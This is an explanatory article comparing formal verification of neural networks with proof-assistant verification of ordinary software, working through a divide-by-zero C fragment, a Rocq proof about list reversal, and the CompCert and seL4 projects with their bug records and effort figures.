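# Formal verification of machine learning models compared with proof-assistant verification of ordinary software

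## What a formal proof about a program or a trained model says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computing system meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Researchers first applied it to ordinary programs and hardware, and later to neural networks. *Verification Techniques for Low-Level Programs* (Pollard, 2019) divides the work into two steps. The first is to write a specification, which is a precise, unambiguous description of what the program should do. The second is to prove that the program meets it.

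### One small program

The paper *seL4*, on an operating system core with a machine-checked proof, opens with a fragment of C in which x, y and z are whole numbers:

```c
if (x < y) z = x / y; else z = y / x;
```

Suppose a tester runs the program with x = 4, y = 2 and then with x = 8, y = 16. The two runs execute every line and take both branches, which testers call full coverage, and neither produces an error. But the program divides by zero in the first branch when x = −1, y = 0, and in the second when x = 0, y = −1. A decent tester would find both errors, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having found them all. Testing every input is impractical even for this program, because two 32-bit integers have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take nearly six hundred years to test at a billion per second.

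A proof works through cases rather than individual inputs. Suppose the specification is that the program never divides by zero. If x < y, the program divides by y, so the proof must show that y ≠ 0, which does not follow from x < y. The proof attempt fails, and the failed step leads to the counterexample x = −1, y = 0. One repair is to require both x and y to be positive. The divisor is then positive in either branch, and a two-line proof covers more than four quintillion pairs of inputs. This requirement on the inputs is called a precondition, and a condition that must hold after the program runs is called a postcondition.

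The proof also depends on what "/" means. A semantics is a mathematical definition of what a program computes, and a proof is always relative to one. Suppose the repair had required only that neither number be zero, and the specification had ruled out every arithmetic error. That requirement would be enough for the unbounded integers of mathematics, but not for 32-bit integers in C, where dividing −2147483648 by −1 gives a number one larger than the type can hold and the C standard leaves the outcome undefined. A proof that used the wrong semantics would be mathematically valid but would not apply to the program that actually runs.

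The proof also does not show that the program is useful. C drops the fractional part of a quotient, so for positive inputs z is 1 when x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. If the programmer wanted the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, the code is useless even though it never divides by zero. Real systems can have the same problem. Pollard recalls that researchers had proved the WPA2 standard for wireless networks secure before others found an attack on it. The attack exploited an ambiguity about timing in the specification and violated none of the proved properties.

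A proof's trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be right for it to mean what it seems to mean. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, sorts this base into the mathematical models of a system's parts (of the processor, say), the parts for which no model exists, and the tools that check the proof. For the C fragment, it includes the compiler, the processor's division circuit and the caller's promise to pass positive numbers. A proof therefore confines doubt to a smaller set of things, and there is good evidence that this is worthwhile. The survey reports that Csmith, a tool that generates test programs, found 79 bugs in the C compiler GCC and 202 in its rival LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. That result does not extend to CompCert's unverified parts.

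### Proof assistants and the kernel

Proofs about real software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, which is too long for a person to check reliably by eye. People, and now AI systems, write such proofs in a program called a proof assistant, which checks each step.

Users seldom write the elementary steps themselves and instead call tactics, small programs that break a goal into simpler goals. For the C fragment, one tactic would split the claim into two parts, that y is not zero when x < y and that x is not zero otherwise. Another would prove each part by arithmetic. Tactics can be elaborate and can have bugs, but a small part of the assistant called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks every finished proof against the rules of the logic, no matter who or what wrote it. If a faulty tactic produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it, as *Formal verification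 of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains for the proof assistant Lean.

In Isabelle, a theorem is a value of a protected data type that only the kernel's functions can create, and those functions are the rules of inference. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) traces the idea to Robin Milner, who kept running out of memory in the early 1970s and saw that a system built this way could discard proofs after checking them. Rocq and Lean instead build a complete proof object and pass it to the kernel, so that a second, independently written checker can check the same object.

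The second check is worthwhile because kernels are software and can have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration in Lean, defines a soundness bug as one that lets false statements through. A single such bug can yield a certified proof of "False", from which any statement follows. The Rocq release notes of September 2025 list a fix for a soundness bug in the check that recursive definitions terminate. In Rocq's logic, a function that never terminates could pass for a proof of any statement. Such bugs are rare enough that Paulson and colleagues credit modern systems with a good record, but people still check important results twice, as with Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026. According to *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), Michael Rubinstein replayed all 175,187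 of the proof's modules through Lean's kernel, then ran a separately written kernel, nanoda, over nearly 1.5 million declarations. Neither check found an error.

No kernel can check whether the theorem is the one its author meant to prove. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a verification researcher's essay, concludes that with a compiler proved correct, the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker. This slightly understates what the user has to trust, since the hardware also has to work, but the essay is right to emphasize the specification and the checker.

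The three proof assistants most relevant here, Coq, Isabelle and Lean, have a common ancestry. In the late 1960s, Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath checked proofs that people had written out step by step. Milner's LCF, from 1972, added tactics as a middle way between writing out every step and full automation. Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand started Coq at the French institute INRIA in 1984, and Lawrence Paulson developed Isabelle from the LCF line at about the same time. Coq's developers have since renamed it Rocq, after Rocquencourt, the site where it began, and completed the change with the Rocq release of March 2025. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that now develops it. *The Lean Theorem Prover (System Description)*, by de Moura, Kong and colleagues, was the first description of Lean and presented its aim as bridging interactive and automated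 proving.

### Automatic solvers

Other tools work without this guidance. The textbook series Software Foundations calls them "push-button" tools. The user supplies a statement, and the tool returns true, false or, sometimes, a message that it ran out of time. SMT solvers, an important family of these tools, look for values that satisfy a set of constraints. Given x + 2y = 20 and x − y = 2, a solver returns x = 8, y = 6. Given x > 0, y > 0 and x + y < 0, it reports that no solution exists.

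A solver of this kind proves a property by showing that no input violates it. For the C fragment, the solver checks whether any x and y satisfy both x < y and y = 0. It finds a solution such as x = −1, y = 0, which is an input that triggers the bug. With the precondition y > 0, the constraints contradict each other, so that branch is safe for every input that meets the precondition.

No tool can do this for all programs. Pollard gives a short C program that searches for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³ and stops when it finds some. If its integers could grow without limit, proving that it never stops would mean proving a case of Fermat's last theorem. Automatic solvers therefore handle only restricted kinds of problem, or fail to answer some questions. A proof assistant can work with almost any statement, but its user has to supply the ideas for the proof.

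Automated solvers and proof assistants also differ in what one has to trust. The Lean project's textbook says that automated systems are built for power and efficiency, "often at the expense of guaranteed soundness". When a large, heavily optimised solver answers "no solution", one has to trust the whole solver unless it also produces a record that a simpler program can check. The Equational Theories Project combined the two kinds of tool by using outside solvers to search for proofs, then rebuilding what they found as Lean proofs for the kernel to check.

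### A trained network as a function

For the purposes of proof, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts with about the smallest possible one:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The 2 and the 1 are its weights (many authors call the added constant a bias). The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear operation like this, a network of any depth would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

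A larger network repeats this many times. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a separate weight, sums the products, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. The layer as a whole computes max(0, Wx + b), where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. The last layer normally leaves out the ReLU and returns scores. A network that reads handwritten digits might take 784 numbers, one for each pixel, and return ten scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a collection of examples. The weights then stay fixed, so the trained network is a fully specified function, like the C fragment.

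In one respect it is an easier object than most programs. Albarghouthi points out that the number of steps in a network is known before it runs, whereas an ordinary loop may go on for as long as its input dictates. And a proof about a network has the same form as before. Take the precondition −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the postcondition f(x) ≤ 3. Then 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so f(x) lies between 0 and 3, and the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the range. Had the postcondition been f(x) ≤ 2, then x = 1 would refute it, since f(1) = 3. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the general problem as

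for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. A network verifier is an automatic tool that looks for an x that satisfies P and breaks Q, or establishes that there is none.

### Sound and complete

Some network verifiers can prove claims that others leave undecided, as a slightly larger network shows. Let g(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x, and let x again run from −1 to 1. The claim g(x) ≤ 1 is true. A fast verifier might bound each ReLU separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can conclude only that their sum is at most 2, and it returns "unknown". This bound is too loose because the two units never reach 1 together. A slower verifier splits the range at zero. On each side, one unit is always 0 and the other is at most 1, which proves the claim.

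Both verifiers are sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved. Only a method that keeps splitting until it has an answer is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it settles every property it accepts. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier may still take too long to be practical.

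A verifier's soundness also depends on the semantics it assumes. Most network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who searched for and found floating-point inputs that violate properties a verifier had proved over the reals.

### Two different tasks

Proving a program fully correct means proving that it computes what its specification defines on every input. Alan Turing did this in 1949 for a routine that computes factorials, and Albarghouthi remarks that proofs of programs still follow Turing's style. Such proofs are possible largely because programmers have reasons for what they write. Someone who writes a factorial loop multiplies the running product by the next number because the product so far is the previous factorial. The proof states that reason as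 an invariant (a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop) and checks it. Finding the right invariant can be hard, but the programmer had a reason that the proof can recover, and if that reason was wrong, the proof fails where the bug is.

Nobody can define mathematically what a cat looks like in pixels, which is why people train networks to recognise cats. For the same reason, Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for deep learning. People can still specify narrower properties, such as that tiny changes to a given picture do not change the network's answer, or that a network advising a pilot never outputs "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

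A trained network has no designer's argument for why a property holds that a proof could follow. A particular weight is 0.0371 because that value helped to reduce the error on the training examples, and no engineer chose it to make the property hold. A network verifier therefore has to calculate what values the units can take over a whole region of inputs at once. When it succeeds, we learn that the property holds, but not necessarily why it holds in terms a person would recognise.

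A few networks have weights that are written rather than learned in training. The compiler Tracr turns programs in a small formal language into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a decision-making network from a description in English. The researchers still run a model checker, an automatic tool, on the function the network computes, rather than relying on the reasons behind the weights. They send the tool's findings back to the language model for repairs.

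## Proving a program correct in a proof assistant, step by step

The usual steps in proving a program correct in a proof assistant are, in order, to define the semantics of the programming language, write the specification, find the invariants and helper lemmas the proof needs, write the proof with tactics, have the kernel check it, and turn the program into executable code. People frequently move back and forth between these steps because a failed proof attempt often exposes a mistake in the program or the specification.

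A function that reverses a list is small enough to take through every step. The obvious way to write it is:

```
rev []       = []
rev (x :: t) = rev t ++ [x]
```

Here [] is the empty list, x :: t is the list that starts with x and continues with the list t, and ++ joins two lists. The function is slow, because ++ has to walk through the whole of its left-hand list, so reversing n elements takes about n²/2 steps. A faster version carries a second list, the accumulator, and moves the elements onto it one at a time:

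```
rev_acc []       a = a
rev_acc (x :: t) a = rev_acc t (x :: a)
```

Starting with an empty accumulator, rev_acc [1,2,3] [] becomes rev_acc [2,3] [1], then rev_acc [3] [2,1], then rev_acc [] [3,2,1], which returns [3,2,1]. This takes about n steps for a list of length n, and a compiler can turn it into a loop. *Theory Itrev*, a chapter of Isabelle's official tutorial, uses the same pair of functions. The task is to prove that the two functions always return the same result.

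### Give the language a semantics

The definitions above already have a mathematical meaning in Rocq because its programming language, Gallina, is part of its logic. A proof can therefore use the defining equations directly. However, every Gallina function must terminate and always return the same result for the same argument. Termination can be harder to prove than the property the programmer wants to verify. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes a common workaround. The programmer adds a counter, called fuel, and the function gives up when the counter reaches zero. Some searches inside the C compiler CompCert start with 10¹² units of fuel, which no real run will use up.

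The alternative is to keep a program in an existing language such as C and describe that language in the logic. In Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, C is then the "object language" and the logic the "metalanguage". The semantics is a set of rules that relate programs to what they do. Two rules are enough for a while loop:

- If the condition is false in state s, the loop ends in s.
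- If the condition is true in s, the body takes s to s′, and the loop started from s′ ends in s″, then the loop started from s ends in s″.

Real C also needs rules for memory, pointers and overflow, and all of these turn up again in the proofs.

Verifying existing C code is the natural choice when the code is already in use or must run without a garbage collector (a background routine that frees unused memory), as an operating system kernel must. Writing the program inside the proof assistant makes the proof much easier and suits programs that mainly transform data. CompCert's developers wrote most of their compiler this way.

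Someone has to formalize the programming language's semantics correctly. CompCert's developers once got C's scoping rules slightly wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé show a program with a global array t of three characters and a local array t of four, followed on the same line by an array s of size sizeof(t). Under the C standard, s should be four bytes long, but CompCert made it three.

### Write the specification

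In the example, the specification is that rev_acc l [] = rev l for every list l, so the slow function, rev, specifies the fast one, rev_acc. Using a simple program as the specification is common because people can read it and run it on a few inputs to see whether it does what they want.

The other choice is to list properties of the result, but the list may omit something essential. Reversing a list twice gives back the original, and reversing it once keeps the same elements, but a function that returns its input unchanged also has both properties. A complete specification would require that, for a list of n elements, the result also has n elements and its element at position i is the original's element at position n + 1 − i. This specification mentions no algorithm, so it suits a reader who doesn't trust rev, but the proof is longer because it has to reason about positions.

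### Find the invariants and helper lemmas

Proofs about recursive functions use induction. To prove a statement for all lists, one proves it for [] and then proves that if it holds for t, it also holds for x :: t. The assumption that it holds for t is the induction hypothesis.

For rev_acc l [] = rev l, the empty case is immediate, since both sides are []. The other case looks like this:

```
hypothesis:       rev_acc t [] = rev t
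goal:             rev_acc (x :: t) [] = rev (x :: t)
goal, simplified: rev_acc t [x] = rev t ++ [x]
```

The proof gets stuck here because the induction hypothesis covers only an empty accumulator, and after one step of the function the accumulator is [x]. The program is correct and the statement is true, but the statement is too weak to serve as its own induction hypothesis.

The remedy is to prove something stronger that covers other accumulators. Simply replacing [] with a variable a gives rev_acc l a = rev l, which is false, as l = [] and a = [1] show. What the function really does is put the reversed list in front of whatever the accumulator already holds:

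rev_acc l a = rev l ++ a

Even this fails if a stays fixed during the induction. The hypothesis is then rev_acc t a = rev t ++ a, while the goal contains rev_acc t (x :: a). The statement has to hold for every a, so that the hypothesis also covers x :: a. With that change the proof goes through:

```
rev_acc (x :: t) a
  = rev_acc t (x :: a)       definition of rev_acc
  = rev t ++ (x :: a)        hypothesis, used for x :: a
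  = (rev t ++ [x]) ++ a      ++ is associative
  = rev (x :: t) ++ a        definition of rev
```

Setting a = [] gives rev_acc l [] = rev l ++ [], and the right-hand side equals rev l because appending [] to a list does not change it. The proof also uses the associativity of ++. Each of these lemmas needs its own short induction, but the standard libraries already contain both.

If the function were a loop, the same discovery would take the form of an invariant. The loop moves elements from l to a, and what stays constant is rev l ++ a:

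| l | a | rev l ++ a |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | [] | [3,2,1] |
| [2,3] | [1] | [3,2,1] |
| [3] | [2,1] | [3,2,1] |
| [] | [3,2,1] | [3,2,1] |

When the loop starts, a is empty and the invariant equals the reversed input. When the loop ends, l is empty, so a is the reversed input.

Once somebody has written down the stronger statement, the rest is routine. Finding it has been the hard part, for a logical reason. In his 1999 survey *The Automation of Proof by Mathematical Induction*, Bundy explains that a program searching for proofs without induction never has to invent a lemma, because ordinary inference will produce any lemma it needs. This follows from a result called cut elimination, which fails for theories with induction. In those theories, the program has to guess a new statement from infinitely many possibilities.

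A guessed generalisation can also be false. Bundy takes the true statement l ++ (l ++ l) = (l ++ l) ++ l, on which induction gets stuck, and generalises it by renaming some of the l's. The version l ++ (k ++ k) = (l ++ k) ++ k works, but l ++ (l ++ k) = (l ++ k) ++ l is false. At the time, nobody had found a rule that always picked the right renaming first. In another of his examples, sorting a list twice is the same as sorting it once. Replacing the sorted list with a variable k gives sort k = k, which is false for the list [2,1]. Trying a new statement on a few small inputs before attempting a proof catches most mistakes of this kind.

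As rules of thumb, *Theory Itrev* recommends replacing constants with variables and proving the statement for all values of any variable that changes in the recursive calls. It notes that if this doesn't help, further generalisation "requires insight into the problem at hand". *Productive use of failure in inductive proof* (Ireland and Bundy, 1996) calls such inventions "eureka steps". Most provers of the time left them to the user, but Ireland and Bundy used the point at which a proof got stuck to suggest what was missing.

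The same pattern turns up in much larger proofs. One example is a compiler that translates arithmetic expressions into code for a stack machine, where the goal is to prove that an expression's code, started on an empty stack, leaves the expression's value there. Induction fails for a + b because the value of a is already on the stack when the code for b starts, so the lemma has to hold for any stack. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a recent case in which the programming agent Claude Code wrote a proof of about 7,800 lines for one compiler pass. The induction required the main theorem to cover every piece of code that might run afterwards, but the agent's first version did not. The agent corrected the statement after Paraskevopoulou pointed this out.

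### Write the proof script

In Rocq, the proof looks like this:

```coq
Lemma rev_acc_app : forall A (l a : list A),
  rev_acc l a = rev l ++ a.
Proof.
  induction l as [| x t IH]; intros a; simpl.
  - reflexivity.
  - rewrite IH. rewrite <- app_assoc. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

Theorem rev_acc_correct : forall A (l : list A),
  rev_acc l [] = rev l.
Proof.
  intros A l. rewrite rev_acc_app. apply app_nil_r.
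Qed.
```

Each command between Proof and Qed is a tactic, and Rocq shows the remaining goals after every one. The tactic "induction" splits the goal into the case [] and the case x :: t, and names the induction hypothesis IH. Then "intros a" picks an arbitrary accumulator, and "simpl" applies the defining equations. In the empty case, both sides are now a, so "reflexivity" proves the goal. In the other case, "rewrite IH" replaces rev_acc t (x :: a) with rev t ++ (x :: a), and the library lemma app_assoc regroups the right-hand side to match. If "intros a" came before "induction", the hypothesis would hold only for that a, and the proof would get stuck as before.

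Isabelle's tutorial proves the lemma in one line, by induction followed by automatic simplification. Scripts like that are quick to write and often still work after small changes to the program. Explicit steps make a proof longer, but they let a reader follow the argument and see where it fails after a change. One could also write the underlying proof object by hand. Paraskevopoulou notes that this would avoid the failures that scripts can have when the automatically chosen name of a hypothesis changes, but that proof objects are harder to repair.

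### Let the kernel check the proof

Rocq's tactics build a proof object, which is a term in Gallina. In this logic a theorem is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has the right type. The kernel checks the finished term at "Qed". Monniaux and Boulmé point out that a tactic can therefore call outside programs without adding to the trusted base.

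The kernel checks that a theorem follows from the axioms, so the user has to check the axioms themselves. CompCert's developers added three: every statement is either true or false, functions that agree on every input are equal, and any two proofs of the same statement are equal. Logicians have shown that these do not lead to a contradiction, but a typo can easily produce an axiom that does. In one of Monniaux and Boulmé's examples, a programmer declares a natural number smaller than 0 instead of smaller than 10. No such number exists, so any statement can be proved from this axiom. A one-line proof that a suitable number exists rules out this mistake.

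Rocq also has switches that turn off parts of the check, including the termination check that keeps users from proving "False". The command "Print Assumptions" lists what a theorem depends on, including any lemma the author left unproved. The list is empty for rev_acc_correct.

Monniaux and Boulmé quote an average of one critical soundness bug a year in Coq. They think it very unlikely that someone would accidentally trigger one and prove a false theorem about a compiler without noticing.

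### Extract or link the running code

The theorem is about a Gallina function, and users normally run something else. Rocq's extractor removes the proofs from a development and prints what remains as a program in another language, usually OCaml. For the example it produces essentially this:

```ocaml
let rec rev_acc l a =
  match l with
  | [] -> a
  | x :: t -> rev_acc t (x :: a)
```

The extractor and the OCaml compiler now belong to the trusted base. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code, though they add that few other large projects have tested the extractor.

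More can go wrong where extracted code meets handwritten code. Suppose a Gallina program calls an OCaml function f that returns the next value of a counter. Rocq treats f as a function that always returns the same result for the same argument, so one can prove that two such calls give equal results, even though they return different values when the program runs. Handwritten functions should therefore either behave like mathematical functions or have their results checked by verified code.

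Some projects avoid extraction to OCaml. CertiCoq, the compiler in Paraskevopoulou's experiment, translates Gallina to C or WebAssembly, and its developers have proved a large part of it correct. If the program was written in C from the start, its developers can compile it with CompCert, or use an ordinary compiler and check the result. The seL4 kernel team uses automatic tools to check the compiled binary against the C semantics. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains that this check means nobody has to trust the compiler.

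### Why no algorithm can do this for every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm H existed, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever. When given its own text, D would stop exactly when it runs forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

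Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none has. For example, suppose a tool could decide whether any given function reverses lists. For any program p and input x, we can write a function that takes a list l, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then returns rev l. This function reverses lists exactly when p stops on x. The tool could therefore decide whether any given program stops on a given input, which is impossible.

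Program correctness remains undecidable even when every program must terminate, as in Rocq. For any program p, consider the function that takes a number n and returns 1 if p stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. This function always terminates, but proving that it returns 0 for every n amounts to proving that p never stops.

No fully automatic tool can give a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko) describes tools that are automatic and correct but sometimes return "unknown", and such tools are useful in practice. A learned prover is also an algorithm, so it cannot succeed on every program either.

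Turing and Rice ruled out a single method that works for all programs, but a particular program such as rev_acc can still be verified. A machine that went through all possible proofs in order of length would eventually find the proof for rev_acc, though far too late to be useful. For any sound proof assistant, some programs never stop but cannot be proved never to stop, since otherwise such a machine could decide whether any program stops. But programmers normally have reasons to believe their programs are correct, and a proof can follow those reasons, so the usual obstacle is the effort of writing the proof.

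### Refinement and the CompCert compiler

Since rev and rev_acc return one result for each input, "correct" could mean "equal". Equality is often too strict for larger systems, so people instead prove refinement, which means that every behaviour of the detailed system is one that the simpler description allows. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified in Rocq. Its specification relates each C program to the machine-level code that the compiler produces from it.

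According to the CompCert manual, a program's behaviour consists of its input and output operations, its accesses to variables that C marks as volatile, and whether and how it ends. Running time and memory use do not count. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), explains why the source program S and the compiled code C need not have exactly the same behaviours. C leaves the order of some evaluations open, and a compiler may pick one. It may also delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses, so that a program that could crash no longer does. Leroy therefore requires the following, where S ⇓ B means that S can show behaviour B:

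if S cannot go wrong, then for all B: C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B

"Going wrong" means doing something undefined, such as reading outside an array. The compiler promises nothing about programs that do.

Working back from the machine code C to the source program S is awkward. If both languages are deterministic, so that each program has exactly one behaviour in a given environment, it is enough to prove that whenever S shows a behaviour B without going wrong, C also shows B. Since C has only one behaviour, it can then do nothing else. This proof is much easier because it can use induction on the steps of S.

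The developers split the work into 15 passes through eight intermediate languages and proved refinement for each pass. Refinements chain together, so the 15 proofs combine to prove refinement for the whole compiler. Within a pass, the proof follows the structure of the program being compiled. To show that the pass translates a + b correctly, one assumes that it translates a and b correctly and then reasons about the addition.

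Leroy's alternative to verifying a compiler pass is to leave it unverified and have a second program, the validator, compare its output with its input. Only the validator needs a proof. By Rice's theorem, no validator can recognise every correct translation, so it will sometimes reject a correct one, and the compiler then reports an error. The error does not violate the specification, which covers only successful compilations. As Leroy notes, a compiler that rejected every program would also meet it. Since 2013, CompCert has used a validator for register allocation, the pass that decides which values to keep in the processor's registers.

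By this theorem, anything proved about the behaviour of the C source also holds for the compiled code. But the theorem covers only the translation from a syntax tree that the compiler has already simplified to an abstract form of assembly language. According to the manual, about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct, including all the optimisations. The proof does not extend to preprocessing, some simplification of the source, and the final assembling and linking.

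Testers have found bugs in CompCert. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it for about six years of processor time using programs generated by their tool Csmith (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Monniaux and Boulmé later reviewed the bugs in CompCert and in CompCert-KVX, a version for another processor.

| Fault | Where it was | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 <= (1 && x) gave 0 instead of 1; five similar bugs | Unverified front end | Wrong code, no warning | Yang and colleagues |
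| Stack offset too large for its 16-bit field | Model of PowerPC assembly | The assembler rejected the code | Yang and colleagues |
| Some multiply-add instructions had their operands in the wrong order | Printing of assembly text | Wrong code in rare cases | Monniaux and Boulmé |
| "nand" came out as "and" (CompCert-KVX) | Printing of assembly text | Wrong code in rare cases | Monniaux and Boulmé |
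| Memory copying went wrong for some choices of registers | Expansion into real instructions | Wrong code on four architectures | Monniaux and Boulmé |

None of these bugs was in a part that had been proved correct. Partly in response to the Csmith results, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number types, where the front-end bugs had been.

Monniaux and Boulmé also found errors in the semantics that the proofs rely on. For several processors, the description of certain instructions omitted registers that the instructions overwrite. This did no harm, because the compiler kept nothing important in those registers. But someone could have added an optimisation that used them, proved it correct in Rocq, and still had a compiler that produced wrong code. They advise testing the description of the processor against real hardware. They consider this more urgent than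 removing the extractor or the axioms from the trusted base. Many researchers have worked on removing them, but neither has caused any known bug in CompCert.

Ordinary compilers can also be very reliable when they do little optimisation. John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later ran two batches of a million random programs through CompCert, GCC and Clang. He found no wrong code from CompCert and one bug in GCC. He argues for CompCert because its code is faster than GCC's and Clang's unoptimised code, and because both would miscompile a few of the programs with optimisation on. According to its manual, CompCert's code runs about twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code and about 10 per cent slower than GCC's code at its first optimisation level. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had passed qualification for a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72 airliners, the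 first time that using a compiler had earned credit towards certifying critical avionics software.

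## How much human work a software proof takes

Most of what researchers know about how much work a large software proof takes comes from one project, the verification of the seL4 microkernel in Isabelle. An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault anywhere in it can damage the whole system. seL4's designers kept the kernel small by moving everything they could out of it, including nearly all device drivers. The remaining 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly manage threads, messages between programs, memory and access rights. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA finished the proof in July 2009.

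All the effort figures in this section are for proofs that people wrote. Learned provers are changing how much human work a proof takes. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, models did most of a verification job that would have taken people an estimated 2.5 person-years.

### The layers of the seL4 proof

The team described the kernel in Isabelle at three levels of detail. For example, in the abstract specification, the scheduler, which decides what runs next, picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority. In the C code, those queues are linked lists, and the scheduler follows pointers.

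| Layer | Where it came from | Lines in Isabelle | Proof that it refines the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | The team wrote it by hand | 4,900 | – |
| Executable specification | A tool translated it from 5,700 lines of Haskell | 13,000 | 110,000 lines |
| C code | The team wrote 8,700 lines of C by hand | 15,000 | 55,000 lines |

The Haskell program was a prototype that the kernel developers could run on simulated hardware while the design was still changing. Nobody has to trust the program or its translation, because the final theorem relates only the C code to the abstract specification.

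For each refinement, the team defined a relation R between the states of the two layers. For example, R requires a linked list in the executable specification to represent the same tree as in the abstract one. They then proved that whenever the detailed kernel takes a step from a state related by R, the abstract kernel can take a step that keeps the two states related. Every run of the C code therefore matches a run that the abstract specification allows. In the model, user programs can change any memory open to them in any way, so the theorem also covers malicious programs. The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, loops forever or follows a null pointer.

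*seL4* lists the assumptions behind these conclusions. In 2009, the team assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache management were correct. They also left out 1,200 lines of C that boot the machine, so the proof covered 7,500 lines. The later check of the compiled binary removed the need to assume the compiler was correct. The model does not represent time, so the proofs do not rule out timing leaks.

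According to the seL4 project's website, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. The project's developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about the hardware and compiler. The project is reporting on its own work, but its record is consistent with what testers found in CompCert.

### The totals in circulation

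Figures for the human work on the seL4 microkernel range from 8 to 25 person-years. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest breakdown. The other figures come from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* and from *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

| Person-years | What the figure counts |
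|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing and writing the kernel: 2 for the Haskell prototype, 0.2 for the C code |
| 11 or 12 | The proof about seL4 itself |
| 20 or 20.5 | That proof, the specifications, and 9 person-years of reusable tools and libraries |
| 22.7 | The kernel and everything in the previous row |
| 25 | The whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped |
| 8 to 10 | The team's estimate for doing it again |

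The figures of 11 and 12 person-years probably describe the same work, since the breakdown has 11 person-years for the two refinement proofs and half a person-year for the specifications. Klein gives 25 person-years as the effort for the verification, whereas *Proof Statistics* includes design and implementation in that figure. Including design and implementation fits the breakdown better, and the dropped work would then account for most of the gap between 22.7 and 25.

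Repeating the seL4 project for a new kernel would take an estimated 8 person-years, about 2 for the kernel and 6 for its proof. Klein puts the total at "10, maybe 8", but he assumes a similar code base and the same team, with its tools and libraries already built, so the estimate is not a reliable guide for a new team.

A 2012 article claimed that verification had made seL4 about 25 times as expensive as a system built without verification, testing or quality assurance. Toby Murray, a member of the team, suggested on the project's mailing list in 2015 that the claim came from comparing the 25 person-years with perhaps one person-year for writing a simple kernel. He recommended using the 2014 figures instead. A standard cost model estimates that a conventionally built kernel of seL4's size would take 4 person-years. The 22.7 person-years are between five and six times that estimate, and the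 8 person-years are twice it.

The 200,000 lines of proof in 2009 include libraries and some proofs that a tool generated, and the two refinement proofs make up 165,000 of them. The team then added proofs about security, the binary and system start-up, which brought the total to 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications by 2014 and more than 600,000 by 2017. The additions up to 2014 took about 8.5 person-years, which none of the totals above include. Ringer and colleagues cite the 20 person-years alongside the 480,000 lines, and Aspinall and Kaliszyk cite them alongside almost 400,000. Dividing either line count by 20 person-years greatly overestimates how fast people write proofs.

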